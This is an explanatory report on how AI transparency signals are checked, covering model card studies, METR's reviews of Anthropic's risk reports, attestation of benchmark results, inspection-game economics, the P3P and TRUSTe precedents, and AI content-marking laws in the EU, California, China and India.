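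Most cards had a section on training (74.3 per cent), but few had one on limitations (17.4 per cent) or evaluation (15.4 per cent). Only 2 per cent covered environmental impact, and most of those sections came from automatic tools that trained the model and wrote part of the card. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent of cards had a limitations section and 47 per cent had an evaluation section.

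Liang and colleagues found performance results in only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards (some 1,300). The true share of cards with scores is probably higher, since developers can put them under other headings. Still, for most of these models, an outsider who reran the developer's tests would have found no result to compare with.

Hugging Face now hosts more than 2.9 million models. In a July 2026 study, Erfan and colleagues ran an open-source tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool converts a model's public information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. It found a licence for 73 per cent of the models and training datasets for 39 per cent. On average, it could fill in only 19.5 per cent of the model-card fields, such as limitations and ethical considerations.

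That average probably makes the cards look worse than they are. No model scored above 50 per cent, but at least a few of the nearly 98,000 must have thorough cards, so the tool presumably missed information written in ordinary prose. The result is a better guide to what software can find in a card than to what a person can, but default checking relies on software.

Smaller studies that examined cards more closely found more information in them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90 per cent included evaluation metrics and roughly 60 per cent described uses the model wasn't suitable for. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12. With so few cards, the true share for popular models could plausibly be between about 45 and 85 per cent. Both studies used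 different samples and definitions from Liang and colleagues, so they can't show whether cards have improved since 2022.

### Whether anyone reads the cards or checks them

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card affects a model's downloads. In November 2022, a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

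The comparison group makes this fairly good evidence that cards attract downloads, but it is much weaker evidence that people read them critically. A fuller card may simply make a model easier to install, and a script can download a model without anyone opening its card. *Learning From the Best* has a similar weakness. It studied popularity using 31 features, including a card's length and whether it contains links or code, but none of them distinguishes a card that explains a model's limitations from one that is merely long.

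Hugging Face publishes guidelines for model cards, but it evidently didn't require cards in 2022, when more than half its models had none. Software can easily check whether a licence field is empty, but checking whether the licence is correct is much harder. There seems to be no published figure for how often Hugging Face or anyone else checks that a licence is correct.

No one seems to have measured how often the scores in model cards are wrong. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what users got when they deployed the models themselves. Such a gap can exist even when the cards are accurate, because a model that scores 90 per cent on a public benchmark can do worse on a clinic's notes if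 they are harder or messier.

An audit could separate these explanations by rerunning the original tests. If an auditor drew 200 scores at random and 10 per cent proved wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. This would be manageable for small models with public tests.

### Scores for the leading developers

Leading developers often publish a longer document called a system card, which also covers safety tests and safeguards. The broadest comparison of what they disclose is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, according to aicatnews' summary, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last.

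The summary's conclusion that transparency is getting sharply worse is stronger than the averages justify, because the Stanford team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. The team also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that ranked lowest. Their very low scores would have reduced the average even if every other company had disclosed as much as before.

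The index has its own conflict of interest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies they score. The team had already finalised the scores, and another member independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

A high score shows that a company has published a lot, not that the information is true. Testing safety claims usually takes information that companies won't publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure, and argues that this can't create trust without public transparency. Private disclosure can still help the public if someone independent examines the evidence and is free to report on it.

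### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its models together. One section covers how much AI is speeding up AI research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to study each new model.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed that section of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public, so an ordinary reader would have been unlikely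 to find the mistake.

METR got much more access for its next review. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

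METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR had weaker terms for an earlier, smaller review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review.

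#### The August risk report

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

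The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. The difference mattered because Anthropic has a safety threshold at a factor of 2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains that threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the pace before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

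METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

#### Evidence that readers can't see

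METR published its broader findings the same day. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

Readers can check only part of this. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether progress had doubled or barely changed. The team also used other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

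Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is credible, and it is also a safety argument, because details of how to accelerate AI research could speed up the race between companies. But the redactions leave the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

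That is still an improvement, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to make the figures look reassuring, and it made a specific correction to the public account of the August report that Anthropic could have disputed. Someone with the power to demand the unredacted evidence could go further. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

#### What Anthropic announced about the threshold

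Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the company's filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
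| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic states that it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible. The system card covers one model, while Anthropic said on 10 November that it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

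The dates don't show whether METR's work prompted the announcement. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, citing its own forecasts. But METR had been interviewing Anthropic's staff for weeks by then, so its work could still have had an influence.

Outsiders can't test the determination because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. They could also easily have missed it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only a changed paragraph in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A customer who carefully read the newest system card would have found the previous day's answer, which covered a single model.

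Some people outside the company had already reached the same conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so any reader of the published documents could have made the same judgement.

Few developers get this much scrutiny. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and safeguards from March to early November 2026, and none of any other company's. This work also requires money and the developer's cooperation. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and its latest assessment relied on eleven weeks of access that Anthropic could have refused.

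### What a signature on a model file proves

A developer can sign a hash of a model's weights, much as a camera signs a picture. A valid signature shows that the holder of the developer's key signed these weights and that nobody has altered them since. This is useful because malicious model files are a known danger on public model sites, according to Erfan and colleagues.

The signature doesn't show that the card is true. If the developer signed only the weights, someone with access to the web page could rewrite the card without breaking the signature. Signing the card as well would prevent that, but if the developer had exaggerated the model's accuracy, the clinic manager would still be reading the exaggerated claim.

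Signatures also cover only exact copies. People often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, to run it on cheaper computers. The compressed copy has a different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it, and the original benchmark scores may not apply to it either.

### Tying a test result to particular weights

Several research projects produce signed records of how a model was trained or tested, and Erfan and colleagues describe four of them. During training, AIBoMGen signs a record that includes hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. AICert connects the training settings, the datasets and the model's outputs. Atlas keeps records of a model's development in a log that outsiders can inspect, and Laminator produces what amounts to a model card with verifiable entries.

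Atlas, Laminator and AICert all rely on special hardware. One kind, a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to be secure even against the computer's owner. To certify a benchmark score, a program in this area would load the model's weights and the test questions, compute a hash of each, run the test and record the score. The processor would then sign the record and a hash of the program, using a key that the manufacturer controls. This signed statement about what the processor ran is called an attestation.

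The clinic's technician could hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the hash in the record. If they matched, the score would belong to this model and not to a better version with the same name. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the technician has no weights to hash. The servers would also have to produce attestations showing that they were using the tested weights when they answered the clinic's request.

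Attestation wouldn't prevent selective reporting. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, and the developer tests it on ten sets of 500 questions but publishes only the best result. Chance alone would typically raise the published score to about 83 per cent, and the attestation would still be genuine. The developer could also have trained the model on the test questions. To rule out selective reporting, the developer would have to log every run, or someone else would have to choose the test in advance.

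The developer also needs suitable hardware and has to repeat the test for every new version, including compressed copies. Checkers have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a flaw in the hardware could let someone forge records. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for special hardware. They show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, but producing one generally takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

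When a small model and the test are both public, rerunning the test is simpler and more convincing than attestation. Attestation is most useful when the two sides want to keep secrets from each other. For example, a group of hospitals could test a company's model on confidential patient notes without giving the company the notes or receiving the model's weights.

Attestation would have done less to settle the questions about Anthropic. It could show that the internal benchmark scores were genuine, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers who had seen it were still unsure how to weigh it. Certifying the 1.97 figure would also have confirmed that Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was correct.

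## Why the parties who could check have little reason to

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's claims, but few signals get that kind of attention, even when a check would take a fraction of a second. AI signals mostly don't meet the conditions required by a well-known argument in economics, which is that infrequent checking shouldn't matter much because honest senders will prove their honesty without being asked.

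### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if people can verify claims, voluntary disclosure leads to full disclosure. Suppose five developers sell models that summarise patients' notes, with accuracies of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. Each developer can publish its model's accuracy or keep quiet, but can't lie.

If all five developers kept quiet, a clinic manager would expect the average, 80 per cent, from each of them. The developers at 90 and 100 would therefore publish. The manager would then expect only 70 per cent from the three silent developers, so the one at 80 would publish too. That would lower the average to 65, and the developer at 70 would publish. Only the developer at 60 would stay silent, and the manager would infer that it was the worst.

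*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument and describes how it fails when senders don't know what their audience wants. For example, an illustrator who admits to using AI may please one client and lose another.

The argument also depends on every sender having something to disclose. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that buyers are wrong to distrust silence if some sellers have no information and can't prove it. Suppose five more developers, with the same spread of accuracies, have never tested their models. The developers at 60 and 70 can now hide among them. The manager would expect about 76 per cent from a silent developer, so neither would gain by publishing.

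The problem is much worse for photographs, because a hoaxer's unsigned picture doesn't stand out when most others are unsigned too. Susser and colleagues point out that checkers could deter people from removing credentials only by treating a missing one as suspicious, which for now would mean suspecting nearly every photograph.

Another problem is that AI watermarks hurt anyone who wants to pass off AI work as human. People who didn't use AI would benefit from proving it, but they can't do that with an AI watermark. A photographer can use a camera that signs its pictures, but a novelist has nothing comparable.

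Disclosure also has to cost almost nothing, but a company loses revenue if customers cancel their subscriptions over a watermark. Above all, somebody has to verify the claims. If a clinic manager never reruns a test, a developer whose product scored 60 per cent can publish a score of 95.

Even where the other conditions hold, people may not distrust silence enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, so they had good reason to withhold bad news.

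Players in an experiment can get feedback after each round showing that silence hid bad news, but someone who believes an unlabelled AI fake on a social platform may never learn that it was fake.

### A simple inspection game

If senders won't reliably disclose, checkers have to catch them. Economists model this as an inspection game between a sender who may cheat and a checker who may look. The sender gains *g* by omitting or faking a signal, but incurs a penalty *F* instead if the checker looks. The checker loses *c* on each check and gains *L* for each violation it catches.

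Neither the checker nor the sender can settle on one option. A checker that always looked would deter all cheating, so its checks would waste money. If it never looked, every sender would cheat and checking would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, the checker checks and the sender cheats just often enough that each leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

When the checker looks at a share *q* of items, a sender who cheats gains *g*(1 − *q*) − *Fq* on average. This is zero when:

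*q* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

When a share *p* of senders cheat, each check earns the checker *pL* − *c* on average. This is zero when:

*p* = *c* / *L*

With *g* = 1, *F* = 9, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, the checker inspects 10 per cent of items, and 5 per cent of senders cheat. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Items checked | Senders who cheat | Items with an uncaught violation |
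|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Penalty rises from 9 to 19 | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Value of a catch rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Value of a catch falls from 20 to 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The higher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in the long run. It makes senders more cautious at first, but the checker then finds fewer violations and checks less, until cheating returns to its old level and slightly more violations go uncaught than before. Making checks easier or rewarding them more does reduce cheating, because the checker will keep looking even when violations are rarer. According to *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), in the standard equilibrium the size of the sender's gain doesn't affect the cheating rate either.

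The last row probably describes many AI signals best. When a check costs more than a catch is worth, the checker never looks and everybody cheats, whatever the penalty. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, derives the same result for an enforcement agency. *L* includes only what a catch is worth to the checker. A fake picture of a flood might send hundreds of people down the wrong road, but the platform has no commercial reason to look if the check costs more than it gains from catching the fake.

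Unreliable detectors lead to more cheating and require more checking. Suppose a check catches only 39 per cent of violations, as the SynthID-Text detector does on passages of 200 tokens. Each check is then worth less to the checker, and the share of senders who cheat rises from 5 to about 13 per cent. The checker also has to inspect about 26 per cent of items, instead of 10 per cent, to keep cheating at that level.

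### When higher penalties do work

The result depends on the checker reacting to what it finds. A regulator can do better by committing to a fixed rate of checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In the example, if the regulator announced that it would check 11 per cent of items, a sender who cheated would lose 0.1 on average, so a sensible sender wouldn't cheat. With such a commitment, a higher penalty would let the regulator check less. At *F* = 19, it would need to check only slightly more than 5 per cent.

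A promise to keep checking is hard to keep. If nobody cheats, the regulator pays for checks that find nothing, and somebody will eventually propose cutting the budget. A platform under pressure to reduce costs would find it even harder to keep checking, unless a law or contract required it to.

Franckx examines another exception. In the basic game a sender either cheats or doesn't, but a company can often comply partly, for example by marking its images but not its text. With several levels of compliance, small changes in the fines may not affect how often senders choose each level, but a large change can move them to different levels.

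Real people also respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game. Some could steal other players' quiz earnings, and others could pay to inspect the potential thieves. Everyone played 15 rounds with low punishments and 15 with high ones, about half starting with the high ones.

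In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent of opportunities and left theft at 50 per cent. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people aren't fully rational. But their players were strangers learning by trial and error over 30 rounds. A large platform or a commercial spammer has years of data on how often checks happen, so it may behave more as the theory predicts.

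### P3P, a signal that browsers did check

A default check can fail when it rewards senders for any signal, true or false, as happened with an earlier web standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). The World Wide Web Consortium published P3P in 2002 to let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that software could read. A site could send a compact policy, a string of short codes describing how it used cookies, which are small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

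Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these policies automatically. By default, it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that disclosed certain practices. Sites therefore had an immediate reason to publish a policy, but the policy didn't have to be true.

For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for nonexistent, missing or contradictory codes. It found errors on 11,176 sites (34 per cent). Many of these sites were on a few large hosting services, and counting each domain once lowers the figure to 24 per cent. The sample also came mostly from one search engine's records, so neither percentage is an exact estimate for the whole web.

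Internet Explorer accepted 99 per cent of the policies, including about 98 per cent of the faulty ones. It checked only for combinations of codes it treated as unsatisfactory, and ignored codes it didn't recognise. Amazon's entire policy was the meaningless code "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK".

Some of the bad policies came from well-meaning technical advice. Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid policy to get around a problem with cookies, and the researchers found it 2,756 times. A blog recommended another policy, which had no detectable errors and appeared 4,360 times. The team checked 30 of the sites that used it by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy that the team could find, and none of the policies on the other sites properly matched the code. The software therefore undercounted misleading policies.

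Cranor (2001) had warned about this nearly nine years earlier, after someone proposed a policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code that effectively meant "just kidding". She called this a clear violation of the specification. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against a deceptive one. In inspection-game terms, sites gained working cookies and nobody imposed the penalty.

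Leon and colleagues thought error rates would fall if Internet Explorer treated faulty policies as unsatisfactory, because companies would then have a reason to correct them. They acknowledged that sites might make other errors that software couldn't easily detect. A stricter browser would have rejected "HONK", but it couldn't have checked what Facebook did with its users' data.

### TRUSTe, a checker that senders paid

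Privacy seals were supposed to supply that knowledge. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, certified websites that met its rules and let them display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified sites with other popular sites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check them for spyware. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

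| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. The association remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

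The likely explanation is that a site with something to hide gains more from a seal than other sites do, and that TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money by refusing or expelling a site. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

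TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may well be true, but TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were measuring different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The results therefore show that visitors who took the seal as a sign of a safe site were mistaken, but they don't show that 50 sites had cheated TRUSTe.

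Errors in the P3P policies of TRUSTe-certified sites are more direct evidence of weak checking. Leon and colleagues found 391 certified sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34 per cent) contained errors. The error rate was no lower than in the whole sample, although TRUSTe could have found the errors with a short program.

BBBOnLine vetted applicants for its privacy seal more strictly, and only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. At the rate for uncertified sites, there would have been about seven, so the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

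Useless seals can stay in use for years because some visitors never learn how little they mean. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes or requiring them to publish complaints. Either measure would give certifiers a reason, independent of their paying customers, to check. C2PA's conformance programme also relies largely on applicants' own statements, so it could benefit from similar measures.

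### Who pays for a check and who benefits

The parties best placed to check AI signals usually pay the costs themselves, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

| Party | Main costs of checking | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | Software, complaints about wrong labels, possibly less engagement | Better information about uploads, a better reputation, compliance with the law |
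| AI companies | Running a detector, disputes over errors, help for people who want to evade it | Customers who value marked output, compliance with the law |
| Browser makers | Clutter, privacy risks, blame for mistakes | A feature that few users ask for |
| Readers | Time and attention | Avoiding an occasional mistake |

Platforms have mixed motives. Susser and colleagues note that companies such as Meta and TikTok, which own both a platform and AI tools, want to know how people use those tools. That gives them a reason to read the signals internally, but not to show viewers the results. AI songs may even benefit a music streaming service for a while if they reduce its licensing costs, though too many could damage its reputation and drive subscribers away.

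An AI company's incentive to mark its text depends on the customer. Susser and colleagues expect businesses that buy AI services to welcome watermarks, because these could show how much the businesses use the services, though their employees may object to the surveillance. But when people use AI for homework or social media posts, the AI company has little reason to produce evidence of its involvement. A company that marks its text also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so each would prefer its competitors to go first.

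Checking a picture in Chrome takes a reader perhaps ten seconds. Somebody who sees 1,000 pictures a day would need nearly three hours to check them all, and most checks would find nothing useful, so it makes sense to check only the few that look suspicious or matter a great deal. But when a person forwards a fake to fifty friends, most of the harm falls on the friends, so even a sensible reader will check less than would be best for everyone.

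### Makers and checkers waiting for each other

Honest makers and checkers would both gain from a working system, but neither gains much by going first. A camera maker has little reason to sign pictures if no browser displays the credentials, and a browser maker has little reason to look for credentials that hardly any pictures have.

Suppose adding signatures costs the camera maker 2 and adding badges costs the browser maker 2, and each gains 10 if both act but nothing otherwise. Each ends up 8 better off if both act, but a company that acts alone loses 2. If neither has acted, neither has a reason to start alone, even though both would be better off if they both acted. The camera maker should go ahead only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the browser maker will follow.

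P3P had the same difficulty. Digiday observed that if browsers weren't using the technology, there was "little reason for websites to use it either". Adoption was higher where sites had more to gain. In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found P3P on 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21 per cent for shopping searches. Internet Explorer's cookie filter gave sites a reason to adopt P3P, but the policies they published in response were often worthless. A platform that promoted any picture with a credential, without testing the credential properly, would encourage worthless credentials in the same way.

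A company that makes both the tools that label content and the software that checks the labels doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Google has its own camera, generator and browser, yet Chrome still checks only when a user asks. Coordination is evidently only part of the problem, because a company that has solved it still risks false labels, clutter and lost privacy. A law can also end the waiting by requiring both labelers and checkers to act.

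### Firms that gain from checking

Some organisations do keep most of the benefit when they catch a fake. A news agency sells pictures that its clients trust, and one fake can lead to an embarrassing correction and perhaps a lost contract. The agency also handles far fewer doubtful pictures than a social platform, so it can spend several minutes on each.

An insurer has an even clearer incentive to check. Suppose checking a photograph of flood damage costs £1 and catching a fake saves a £2,000 payout. Checking every claim is worthwhile if it catches a fake in more than one claim in 2,000. If the check catches only half of the fakes, it is still worthwhile when more than one claim in 1,000 contains a fake.

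The insurer can also make the unravelling argument hold. It could require customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture, and investigate any claim that arrives without a signature. Every customer would then have a way to disclose, so a missing signature would be suspicious. A news agency could require the same of its own photographers, but not of a passer-by who filmed the flood.

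Other institutions have reasons to measure AI content even when they can't judge each item reliably. Susser and colleagues describe how arXiv, where scientists share papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not passed review, because AI-written submissions were overwhelming its moderators. Watermarks could have given arXiv better figures on how much of each category was AI-written. Streaming services have a financial reason, since fraudsters have used AI songs to divert royalties from human artists.

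Checking provenance and disclosure signals mostly protects the organisation that does it. An insurer that rejects a faked photograph of a flooded street has no particular reason to tell the social platform where the same picture is spreading.

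## Laws that require marking, detection and display

Laws can require companies to mark or check content when they have little commercial reason to do so. *The Rise of AI Transparency Laws* (2026), a tracker by a company that sells AI detection, counted 123 binding instruments worldwide shortly before new rules took effect in the EU and California on 2 August 2026. The main laws all require AI companies to mark at least some of their output, but they differ much more on whether anyone has to look for the marks.

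| Duty | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark content | AI providers, including for text | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users, but not for text | AI providers, including for text | Services that create synthetic pictures, video or audio |
| Offer a detector | Output must be detectable, and a voluntary code promises free detectors | Free public detector | None | None |
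| Preserve signals | The code encourages platforms to do so | Large platforms, from 2027 | Ban on malicious removal | Services may not allow removal |
| Check uploads | No duty in Article 50 | Large platforms, from 2027 | Platforms | Large platforms |
| Show a label | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | AI tools must offer one, and platforms must show origin data from 2027 | AI providers and platforms | AI services and large platforms |
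| Submit to audit | Documents and access for authorities on request | None | Labelling documents with regulatory filings | None |

Suppose someone makes a realistic AI picture of a real street under water and uploads it to a large social platform. China and India already require the platform to check the picture. California will require this from January 2027, while the EU's AI transparency rules leave the decision to the platform.

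Other American states are following California. Utah forbids platforms to remove provenance data and requires them to let users view it, but has a safe harbour for companies with reasonable safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). Washington State's version takes effect on 1 February 2027.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, which supply an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make sure others can detect that it is AI-made. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

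The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so a news site that published the fake flood would have to label it. A private person who posted the same picture would not have to, because the Act puts no obligations on end-users (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). The provider's mark is therefore the only signal that Article 50 requires for hoaxes by private individuals, and it helps other people only if a platform or a suspicious reader looks for it.

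The duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says the new deadlines allow time to get standards and support measures ready first. *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that deployers got no such delay. For four months, a news site could have been breaking the law by not labelling a deepfake even though the company whose tool made it did not yet have to mark the tool's output.

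Providers that don't mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

Several bodies share enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office handles systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that these authorities may interpret Article 50 differently.

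### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which gives engineers little guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, adds some detail. Companies that sign the voluntary code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to persuade individual authorities that their own methods are adequate. But signing is not "a safe harbour", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and authorities can still investigate what signatories do.

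For pictures, video, audio and text in files such as PDFs, the code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text needs none. Signatories must also provide a free detector for each kind of mark, and detectors for content the public may see must be available to the public.

The code makes an exception for plain text, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their text detectors off the public web. Because results for text are less reliable, signatories may limit access to verified experts, but only until better detectors become standard. The code's list of experts is much like Anthropic's and also leaves out students. People who can use a detector have the right to download a signed record of the result, with a hash of the content and the time of the test. A university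 could be asked to produce that record in a dispute.

The code is much weaker on what happens after a file leaves the generator. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata when their AI tools edit a file, and must forbid users from removing it. Those that also run a social platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata there. Google and Meta could therefore meet every binding commitment in the code while their platforms stripped the metadata from each upload.

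WITNESS (2026), which helped draft the code, objects that the metadata has to record only whether AI made or altered the content, along with a signature and, where the system has a clock, a timestamp. Signatories don't have to name the tool or the type of edit. If somebody has removed a litter bin from a photograph of a real flood, the reader most needs to know the type of edit. WITNESS also objects that the code only encourages developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to build in marking. A company that offers such a model to the public as a finished app still has to mark the output, because Article 50 doesn't exempt open-source systems, but somebody who runs the model on a home computer can leave the mark out.

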